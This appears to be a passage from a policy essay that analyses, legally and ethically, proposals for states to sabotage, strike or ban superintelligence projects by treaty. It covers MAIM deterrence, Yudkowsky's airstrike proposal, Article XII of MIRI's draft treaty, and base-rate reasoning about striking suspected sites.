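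Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that governments will not build an inspection system unless forced to. They are partly right, but a mistaken estimate does more damage if a government has promised to act on it. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, recounts a CNN report that an American military analyst used a language model that spring to write an intelligence report. The analyst's report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept the ship. A search would at least have settled what the ship was carrying, whereas searching a data centre might not settle how dangerous a half-trained model is.

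The most serious objection is that sabotage could lead to nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. They argue that China might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of attacking. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that if AI projects become very hard to hack or sabotage, missile attack will be the only threat left, and the situation will become dangerously unstable.

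Hendrycks and Khoja argue that rational states that race without cooperating will escalate anyway, and that a ladder of mild measures gives them points at which to stop. They advise states not to protect their AI projects so heavily that only missiles could reach them. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should want data centres in remote places and less than the strongest possible cybersecurity. But weak security would also help thieves copy the model, which would create a second dangerous project. A company also seems unlikely to deliberately leave its most valuable property open to sabotage by a foreign intelligence service.

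Sabotage may not stop the research. Developers can restart from a saved copy and rebuild what they have lost. In the exercises Abecassis has watched, where players act as the American and Chinese governments, sabotage slowed both sides but never halted either. He expects the saboteur to end up threatening unrelated targets as punishment, because a state would accept a delay for a chance at world dominance. A team at RAND, an American research organisation, objected that a state loses about as much by stopping voluntarily as by having its project sabotaged, so it might as well carry on.

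Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if it only slows a rival. The rival has to spend money on protection, and may choose less risky methods to avoid provoking an attack. They add that if it ignores every warning and fortifies its data centres, other states will have ample proof of its belligerent intentions. That last claim is unconvincing, because a peaceful country would also fortify its data centres if others were threatening to attack them.

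### Leaders who do not believe in the danger

All of these arguments assume that governments take superintelligence seriously, which Rendall and colleagues doubt. They write that superintelligence is still only a theoretical possibility, and that leaders with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless.

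Hendrycks and Khoja had argued a year earlier that intelligence analysts in both countries would understand the stakes, and some analysts in Washington clearly do. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, which recommends that American officials rehearse how and when they might intervene to stop China from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at a wide variety of tasks. The passages quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* call bombing the final and most dangerous option, although the headline makes it sound like the plan. The CNAS report also finds that AGI is not yet the guiding aim in China that it is in Silicon Valley.

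Disbelief makes an attack less likely for now, though Rendall and colleagues think it also leads governments to underestimate the risk of losing control. They add that a state might still risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Leaders could therefore ignore the problem for years and then become alarmed within weeks, with no agreed red lines and little time to negotiate any.

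### Fear of dominance as a cause for attack

The writers on MAIM mostly discuss whether it would work, but Hendrycks and Khoja make one moral claim. Responding to the RAND team, who had called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", they argue that a bid for total dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, and that sabotage is then a form of self-defence.

The just-war tradition mostly opposes preventive attacks. In 1625 the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius denied that a state may attack merely because it might be attacked. In 1758 Vattel wrote that a neighbour's growing power did not justify an attack unless the neighbour had also shown itself to be unjust or ambitious. Walzer adds that power is always shifting, so states that fought to preserve the balance would fight endlessly and achieve little.

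Superintelligence weakens part of this case. A country that waits too long to respond to an ordinary rise in a rival's power can still rearm or look for allies. Neither would help if the rival gained a lead that nobody could ever reverse. But a state does no wrong just by growing stronger. An American laboratory might build superintelligence to cure diseases or make money, and its government might have no plan to use the system against anyone. Other countries would see that the system could bring dominance, but Hendrycks and Khoja are too quick to treat building it as an attempt to dominate.

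Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that America's adversaries may be unsure whether AI can give any country a decisive advantage, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would want to use it to threaten their survival. If each of these has a 50% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that the United States would threaten a rival's survival is one in eight. That is high enough to justify spying, diplomatic pressure and perhaps the interruption of a training run, but not a nuclear war with a country that would probably leave its rivals alone. The true chance may be lower. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that military AI at this level would not protect its owner from an enemy's nuclear weapons, because hiding and launching them is easier than finding or stopping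 them.

What the frightened government expects to lose also matters. Delaney counts China as disempowered if the Communist Party falls or if China stops being a great power. No people has a right to be a great power, and communal integrity protects a small country's self-government as much as a large one's. Walzer would allow China to resist a foreign plan to overthrow its government. Under Luban's standard, the party's wish to stay in office would count for little if the Chinese people had not consented to its rule, but the danger of their being killed or conquered would still count.

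### Conquest and loss of control

Hendrycks and Khoja's second reason for sabotage is that nobody might be able to control the finished system, which they think would worry even the leading state's allies. This is a better reason than fear of conquest, because it does not depend on suspecting the rival of bad intentions. The leading government would have to decide to attack, and other states could try to deter it or persuade it not to. But if a laboratory lost control of its system, harm might follow without anyone deciding to cause it.

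A government that justifies sabotage on the grounds that superintelligence is uncontrollable has to apply the same reasoning to its own laboratories. If China disabled an American project for this reason and then continued with its own, it would only have moved the danger from one country to another. It would also have to choose its methods differently from a government that fears conquest. Halting a training run makes an accident less likely, but secretly corrupting the training data may leave a working system with faults that its developers do not understand. Those faults should alarm a government that fears an accident, even though one that fears conquest might welcome them because its rival could no longer trust its own AI.

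### When each side claims the same right

MAIM gives every state the same right to sabotage the others. Its inventors accept this, and in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* they imagine Beijing in the lead and Washington considering how to respond. TechRadar asks whether China would be justified under MAIM in bombing American data centres. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, published in China's state-run Global Times, called talk of attacking civilian infrastructure indistinguishable from terrorism. It warned that the world's digital order would collapse once any country's supercomputers or power grids could be labelled a strategic threat.

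Two states can hold the same right without contradiction if that right enforces a rule that binds them both. For example, they might agree that neither will build superintelligence alone and that each may stop the other from trying. Their claims conflict when each asserts a right both to sabotage its rival's work and to continue its own. China would see its sabotage as self-defence, and the United States would see its retaliation the same way. They cannot both be right, and there is no court they both accept that could decide between them.

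Other countries could claim the right too. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Letting every frightened nuclear power judge for itself when to strike would come close to the general right to preventive war that Luban rejects.

Some defenders of nuclear deterrence have argued that a government may threaten to do something wrong if making the threat means it never has to do it. The philosopher Gregory Kavka defended a version of this view in 1978. A government would need this argument to justify threatening to bomb data centres in a nuclear-armed country, or to punish a rival by attacking things unconnected with AI. It would not need the argument to justify threatening to interrupt a training run, because interrupting the run might be permissible.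 But the argument only works if the threat almost never has to be carried out, and a rival cannot reliably avoid crossing a red line if it doesn't know where the line is.

### Whether cyber sabotage is lawful

Some of the milder measures may be lawful. In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, consider poisoning the data that China uses to develop AI. They think this would probably not be a use of force, and nor would the vast majority of cyber operations, including many that disrupt their targets. They find no rule of international law that makes cyber sabotage wrongful in itself, just as they find none against spying. They say they are not recommending such sabotage.

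Corn and Jensen accept that sabotage would become unlawful intervention if it amounted to coercion, for example if the United States meant to dictate China's choices. This is a serious difficulty for MAIM, because deterrence works only if a rival knows about the threat and changes its plans in response. A secret operation that only slows a rival's research may not coerce it, because the rival does not know that anyone wants it to give in. Their argument therefore covers hidden sabotage better than the open threats that MAIM needs.

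Many governments would not go as far as Corn and Jensen, even on hidden sabotage, because these governments think disabling another state's computers violates its sovereignty. Corn and Jensen point out that states have long used sabotage in peacetime, but this is weak evidence that the law allows it, because saboteurs usually deny what they have done. In one of Corn and Jensen's examples, German agents destroyed a munitions depot in New York harbour in 1916, while the United States was still neutral. In 1939 a claims commission held Germany liable, though under a post-war treaty.

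Their legal analysis does not support the claim that MAIM is self-defence. They conclude that China's development of AI is extremely unlikely to count as an armed attack, even an imminent one, which rules out a forcible response. In most cases that development would not be an unlawful intervention either, so the United States could not justify sabotage as a countermeasure. A government that escalated to missile strikes would need the Security Council's approval, and either country could veto it.

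### Restraint by the leading state

Several researchers would rather reduce the fear than rely on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours making the AI industry more resilient. That is nearly the opposite of what MAIM recommends, because a resilient industry is hard to sabotage.

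Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it became able to. Promises are easy to make, and they find two reasons why even promises backed by penalties might fail. Superintelligence could be worth so much that any penalty would look trivial afterwards. The government that made the promise may also have been replaced by then, or have changed its mind once it had the power. Spending money to look peaceful does not help much, because an aggressive state would spend the same amount to avoid being attacked before it was ready to strike.

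Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining many measures that are weak on their own. American developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Congress could require the president to consult it before any first strike, including a covert one. More speculatively, the United States could keep a large share of its AI chips in a foreign country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promises. They admit that the United States is very unlikely to agree to this today, and that an aggressive United States might take the chips back.

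No set of measures would reassure a government that was certain the United States meant to crush it. But most governments will be less certain, and Patell and Guest argue that restraint only has to lower their fear enough to make an attack look like a bad idea. The restraint also need not last for ever if rivals expect to catch up.

Patell and Guest argue that restraint is good for the United States, which would be safer if nobody felt driven to attack it. They do not claim that it owes restraint to anybody. A state cannot owe its rivals freedom from all fear, because any government could then obstruct its neighbours by claiming to be frightened. But when the fear is reasonable and the leading state could reduce it with little sacrifice, refusing to do so exposes people in both countries to the risk of a needless war. Vattel thought that if a state with a record of injustice was about to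 become much more powerful, its neighbours could demand guarantees from it, and could use force if it refused. Using force on those grounds is too dangerous between nuclear powers, but asking for guarantees is sensible. A frightened government should ask for them before it considers sabotage, and the leading state should have a good reason for any that it refuses.

Even a sincere promise not to attack anyone does nothing to reduce the danger that the laboratory will lose control of what it builds. To address that danger, the leading state would have to let outsiders examine the evidence that its system is safe, and stop if it had none. It would owe this to every country that shares the risk. Under MAIM, only states that can carry out sabotage have much influence over what the leading state builds, but people in Kenya or Peru would have as much to lose as people in China.

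## Draft treaties that would enforce a superintelligence ban on outsiders

Some researchers want governments to ban superintelligence by treaty instead of threatening one another's projects. A ban would protect nobody if one country ignored it and built a system that escaped control, so the main draft treaties would let members use force against any country that tried to build superintelligence, including countries that never signed. Members would give up superintelligence themselves, so they would be less open to the charge of hypocrisy than governments that sabotage a rival while continuing their own work, but they would still be enforcing a rule on countries that had not accepted it.

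### Yudkowsky's airstrike proposal

In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called in TIME magazine for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs. In the article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of chips, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and should fear a war less than a breach of the halt.

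Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that Yudkowsky wanted to threaten countries that defied a superintelligence ban with nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant conventional weapons and supports the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. But he did think governments should bomb a prohibited data centre even if the country that owned it had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate. He argued that if the United States, Britain and China believed a Russian computing centre might kill everyone, Russia should know in advance that they would attack it. He accepted that most treaties bind only the states that sign them, and that a promise to strike an outsider would be extraordinary. He cited Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a precedent, but no treaty had authorised that raid and the Security Council condemned it.

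Yudkowsky's 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, written after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, condemns such attacks and presents the proposal as a use of lawful force. It argues that every government should know what would trigger force under an AI ban and be able to avoid it, just as people who know the tax laws can pay their taxes and never meet the police.

Yudkowsky thinks that when a product endangers only customers who know the risks, the matter should be left to them and the company. When it endangers bystanders, he would leave it to local or national law. He thinks treaties should deal with products that can kill people on the other side of the planet, as superintelligence could. He recalls making this point to supporters of the American data-centre bill, who later added its ban on chip exports to countries without similar laws.

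His main example is North Korea, which he believes has about 50 nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he thinks diplomats should explain that the United States and China were terrified and would destroy the building with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, but would accept the risk. He thinks blunt warnings prevent wars, and cites a historical view that Hitler misread Britain's polite warnings about Poland in 1939.

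Clear warnings are better than vague ones, but predictability does not make force lawful. A protection racket is also predictable, and shopkeepers can avoid violence by paying. One reader of the essay objected that states often use force arbitrarily, and that Parliament's war against Charles I was legitimate because the king had broken norms, not because of Parliament's official position. A ban enforced by airstrike would need a rule that also binds the enforcers, and some reason for outsiders to accept their judgement.

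### What the MIRI draft would ban

The draft treaty *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would have halted AI development above a set amount of computing. In November 2025, MIRI published a much fuller text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop work towards superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades.

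The draft measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. It would forbid runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. The upper limit is strict enough that it would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about four times as many operations.

Companies could keep running existing models. But anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to move the hardware into a monitored building. The American rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies starts at about 750 H100s.

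Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train now would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would have to report training it. The draft would therefore also restrict research that would make general AI much more capable or greatly reduce the computing needed to train it, while allowing work on particular uses such as medical diagnosis. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

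The drafters wanted the halt to begin before AI systems could do much AI research themselves. After that point, inspectors would also have to monitor what existing models were doing, which is much harder than detecting a new training run. If that automation has already begun, as Rendall and colleagues think it arguably has, a treaty signed now might need more intrusive inspections than the draft describes.

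### Inspections and disputes

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would run the agreement by consensus. A technical body would track chips and monitor the buildings that house them. Any member could request a short-notice inspection, and if the council approved, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Inspectors could make at most 20 such visits a year to any one country. The United States and China would also check compliance through their own intelligence services, and all members would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

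Article XI deals with disputes. A member accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the council found a violation, it could impose closer monitoring, require the member to give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues hope that members would wait for a ruling before using force, but concede that no agreement can force a frightened state to do so.

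### Article XII on the use of force

Article XII begins with the claim that superintelligence developed anywhere would threaten every member, so self-defence may require pre-emptive action. It then lets any member act on "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is developing superintelligence, or imminently intends to, in violation of the agreement. It does not define credible evidence or require anyone else to examine it first. One government could therefore attack based on its own intelligence, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003.

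Force is meant to be a last resort. Except in emergencies, members would first try measures such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. Members could easily end up using the emergency exception in most cases, because a government that feared a training run would finish within weeks would probably call it an emergency.

Any action must be necessary and proportionate. The article permits cyber sabotage, chip seizures, and military strikes on AI hardware and on facilities that directly enable AI development. It does not permit attacks on unrelated targets, which some supporters of deterrence by sabotage would threaten.

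Members must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The law of war is stricter, because an attacker must call off a strike if it expects excessive civilian harm, however important the mission. This matters because a data centre may serve many customers who have nothing to do with the danger. In March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain (Moffet and Travers, *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, 2026). ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) finds no public proof that these data centres were being used for military work. It adds that attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target before striking, and must treat a data centre as civilian if they lack enough information.

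The draft forbids members to use an attack as a pretext for seizing territory or resources, changing a regime or pursuing broader military aims. That would prohibit the kind of expansion of aims that happened in Libya. The draft has no provision for a government that rebuilds its laboratory after every raid. Some members would probably want to remove such a government.

The attacker must publish a statement at the start, or as soon as security permits, explaining the attack's purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. This is one of the best parts of the article, because it shows the target how to end the attack and lets everybody else hold the attacker to its word. But a government that carried out secret sabotage might claim for years that security did not yet permit a statement. The attack must end once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has stopped,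 the owner verifiably surrenders or destroys the chips, or the attacker decides that the threat has passed.

Other members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these requirements. The Executive Council reviews each action and can penalise a member whose attack was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed. The draft does not provide compensation for victims of a mistaken attack, though Buchanan and Keohane thought such compensation essential to any scheme for preventive force.

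An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its drafters wrote that they were neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. Article XII of that version also required the council to report its reviews to a conference of all the members. The November text drops that requirement, so two governments would review attacks they might have carried out themselves.

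Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar treaties usually leave the threat of force unstated. They think stating it deters violations better and makes it possible to set limits on its use. That is a fair defence, since frightened governments would consider force with or without a treaty. But written permission also makes an attack easier to justify at home, and a government may give the permission more weight than the limits.

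### Whether Article 51 covers a development project

Article 51 of the UN Charter allows self-defence only against an armed attack, and training a model is not an armed attack. Even on the wider reading in the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?*, the attack must be actual or imminent. Scher and colleagues call their proposed strikes pre-emptive, but most would be preventive, because the dangerous system would not exist yet.

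They answer that superintelligence would be so fast and destructive that waiting for an attack would leave no time for defence. That is a good reason for a new rule, but it does not show that the existing right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter already covers training runs. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, argues that the Charter and the law of war pay too little attention to how states develop technologies such as AI in peacetime. Article 51 was not written to fill that gap, but governments could do so with a treaty.

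A state that bombed a laboratory could not plead necessity either, because under the International Law Commission's articles necessity never excuses breaches of the most basic rules, including the ban on aggression. If nearly all states came to accept strikes on such projects as self-defence, the law might gradually change. Until then, a government that attacked without the Security Council's approval would probably be breaking the law, even if it had good moral reasons.

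### Binding states that never signed

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it. A country that never joined MIRI's agreement therefore cannot violate its articles, although Article XII is worded as if such a country could.

Scher and colleagues cite North Korea, which faced sanctions after its 2006 nuclear test even though it had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the Security Council imposed those sanctions, and its decisions bind all UN members. The treaty's other members had no power of their own to punish a country that had left.

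Enforcing MIRI's draft agreement would be easier to justify against countries that sign it. The African Union's founding treaty lets the Union intervene in a member state over war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity, and its members accepted this when they joined. A government could similarly agree in advance that others may disable its chips. Leaving the agreement would be much harder than leaving most treaties. A departing country would have to give a year's notice and give up or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still face attack afterwards if it worked on superintelligence.

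The Security Council could also make a ban binding on all states. In 2004 it ordered them to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. If the United States and China won the necessary votes, they could impose a ban on superintelligence in the same way. The draft mentions the Council only as somewhere to appeal before using force. A ban adopted by the Council would solve much of the legal problem, except in a dispute with a country that has a veto.

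If Druzin and colleagues are right that states already have a duty to regulate AI, that duty binds even countries that have not joined a treaty. But other states could respond to a breach only with countermeasures that do not involve force.

The moral objection to binding outsiders is weaker than the legal one. A country that refuses to sign has broken no promise, but the people it endangers abroad could legitimately complain even if no treaty existed. That complaint applies to work that might kill them, but it doesn't justify every rule in the draft. A university outside the coalition that runs 20 chips to study proteins endangers nobody, and a foreign government that wants to inspect it for convenience needs the consent of the university's country.

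MIRI expects to deal with most outsiders through trade. Members would get help with costs and access to the coalition's computers, while outsiders would get no advanced chips and could not sell their AI services to members. Outsiders' existing chips would wear out or become obsolete. If an outsider still worked towards superintelligence, the coalition would escalate to sabotage. MIRI's *Summary* adds that members would not themselves have to enforce the ban on outsiders, but must not impede reasonable measures by others.

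MIRI offers North Korea and Iran as examples of how to treat holdouts. Neither is encouraging, since North Korea built its bombs anyway and inspectors have lost track of much of Iran's uranium. Denying holdouts chips is more promising because so few companies can make the best ones, and it doesn't require their consent.

### Whether the United States and China may judge everyone else

Scher and colleagues give the council's power to the United States and China because they lead in AI and no agreement would work without them. They also think a small council could respond faster. These are practical reasons to include both governments, but they do not explain why Brazil or Nigeria should accept the two countries' judgement.

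Under the draft, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve every monitored training run, wherever it took place. Other members could suggest amendments, but the council could ignore them and amend the agreement by itself, so two governments could change every other member's duties. MIRI used the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model, but the council that oversees that convention has 41 members from every region.

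Distrust between American and Chinese officials gives the arrangement one real safeguard. If both governments concluded that a third country was building superintelligence, their finding would be more credible than either's word alone. Both would also have given up the technology, whereas the five recognised nuclear powers kept their own bombs when they asked other states not to build any. But their rivalry would not protect a small country if both powers wanted the same thing from it, such as an end to competition from its AI companies.

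Restoring the conference of all members and letting other countries elect some of the council would each help. A larger council would decide more slowly, but it would not have to approve every emergency measure. It could set the standard of evidence beforehand and judge afterwards whether an attack met that standard.

### When the offender is a superpower

The council works by consensus, and the articles on inspections and disputes do not exclude an accused government from the decision. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection of its own data centres. Article XII would still let China attack an American project on its own judgement. The treaty would then depend on much the same threats as deterrence by sabotage between the two countries that matter most.

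Scher and colleagues discuss better options. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centres that would let either government permanently shut down the other's chips. New chips could stop working unless several countries regularly renewed their licences. The two governments could also keep important equipment in a third country, much as Patell and Guest suggest for American chips. These arrangements would kill nobody, and each side would have agreed to them in advance. But they would be hard to negotiate, because a switch that stops dangerous training might also stop computers that a hospital or an army relies on.

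Conjecture, an AI company, and ControlAI, a campaign group, have proposed that middle powers act without waiting for the superpowers. Their agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of both the world's economic output and its population. The European Union and India together would roughly meet both conditions. Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to outsiders and restrict imports of AI services from them. As an outsider's research became more dangerous, penalties would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation.

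All members would impose each penalty together, so that a superpower could not easily retaliate against just one of them. They would also declare that extremely dangerous AI research is an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, and claim a right of self-defence against it. If the United States or China joined, the other would come under much more pressure to follow. But a fifth of the world cannot change Article 51 of the UN Charter for everybody, because amending the Charter takes two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council.

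In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht praises the plan for being honest about what it would take, but considers it politically impossible. The plan would require governments to threaten a former ally for a global cause, give them no way to back down and reward any member that defected. Forethought, a research organisation, advises middle powers to do nearly the opposite: to help the United States beat China and use the American need for their help to bargain. That might protect their interests but would do little to slow the race.

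One of the plan's designers accepts that Washington could pressure members one at a time, and suggests heavy penalties for those that defect. He thinks the coalition would hold only if its leaders believed that superintelligence would destroy their countries or leave them at a superpower's mercy. That condition is hard to meet, but governments have made large sacrifices for alliances when they felt threatened enough.

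The milder penalties are much easier to defend than the severe ones. A Dutch company makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory. Withholding the machines and memory would directly slow a dangerous programme. But isolating the American or Chinese economy would impoverish people worldwide, including in the coalition's own countries, and a military threat from the coalition against either superpower would be hard to believe.

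### Eighty million expected deaths

The strongest case for force seems to rest on expected deaths. If an AI programme has a 1 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected toll is 80 million, roughly as many as died in the Second World War. Compared with that, a raid that killed 500 people, or even 500,000, would look clearly proportionate. Even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction gives an expected toll of 8,000.

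An estimate of the raid's benefit should include only the part of the danger it removes. Suppose the raid only delays the programme and cuts the chance of extinction from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent. It then saves 8 million lives on average. If it also has a 2 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war that kills a billion people, it causes 20 million deaths on average, and the case for it fails. If the chance of war is only 0.5 per cent, it causes 5 million deaths on average and looks justified. Nobody can estimate these probabilities well enough to know which answer is right.

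Critics also object that when billions of lives are at stake, such reasoning lets almost any claimed danger outweigh almost any number of certain deaths. In 2007 Yudkowsky himself named a version of this problem "Pascal's mugging", after a mugger who gets money by promising or threatening something enormous but absurdly unlikely. Defenders reply that 1 per cent is not absurdly unlikely. Scher and colleagues point out that many experts put the risk at around 10 per cent, and that nuclear regulators guard against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and could kill far fewer people. That is a good argument for strict regulation, but not for military attack, which nuclear regulators don't use against reactor owners who break the rules.

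Philosophers who share Nozick's view of rights deny that adding up harms and benefits can justify violating those rights, whatever the total, but many make an exception for catastrophe. Walzer allows a government to override the rules that protect civilians in a "supreme emergency", when the danger is extreme and imminent. He thinks Britain's bombing of German cities may have met that test early in the Second World War, when Britain seemed to have no other way to prevent a Nazi victory, but not later. Human extinction is clearly extreme enough, but a government would still have to show that the danger was imminent and that nothing milder would work.

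Yudkowsky rejects the argument that a belief in extinction must be false because someone might use it to justify anything. The size of a danger does not depend on what people do about it. He also denies that a great danger justifies any desperate act. However certain you are that your child has cancer, he writes, killing puppies will not cure it. He is arguing against attacks by individuals, but airstrikes face the same test of whether they would work. Destroying one laboratory achieves little if a dozen others carry on, and he proposes airstrikes only to protect a ban that is already working. Without such a ban, the figure of 80 million measures only the danger, and a strike may save almost no lives.

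### One dangerous site in a hundred

The evidence for a strike can also be much weaker than it sounds. Suppose intelligence agencies are watching 1,000 suspected sites, and 10 of them are developing superintelligence. The agencies judge each site correctly 90 per cent of the time.

| | Dangerous sites | Harmless sites | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as dangerous | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 891 | 892 |
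| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the 108 flagged sites, about 8 per cent, are dangerous. The agencies wrongly flag so many because there are far more harmless sites than dangerous ones. A minister who heard that the intelligence was 90 per cent accurate might easily think that a flagged site had a 90 per cent chance of being dangerous.

A government that looked only at expected deaths could justify bombing all 108 sites. If each raid killed 50 people, 5,400 would die, 4,950 of them at harmless sites. But if each of the nine dangerous sites had a 1 per cent chance of killing everybody, leaving them alone would cause about 700 million expected deaths. An 8 per cent chance that a building is dangerous is a good reason to inspect it, but a very poor reason to kill the people inside. A treaty therefore needs a standard of evidence that high stakes cannot override.

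A second check would help a great deal if it were equally accurate and completely independent. It would leave about 18 flagged sites, of which 8, or 45 per cent, would be dangerous. A third such check would raise that share to about 88 per cent. But intelligence reports are often less independent than they look, because several agencies may rely on the same informant or share the same assumption, as they did over Iraq.

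Inspectors could resolve many of the doubts, but the draft allows only 20 short-notice visits a year. If all 108 flagged sites were in one country, visiting them would take more than five years. A country outside the agreement would not have to admit inspectors.

A working treaty could improve these odds before anyone considered force. If members declared their chips and let inspectors monitor them, the agencies could remove many harmless sites from the list. If 1 in 10 of the remaining sites were dangerous, agencies using the same intelligence would be right about half the time when they flagged a site. Sites that governments refused to open would attract more suspicion, though refusal proves little by itself, as Iraq showed.
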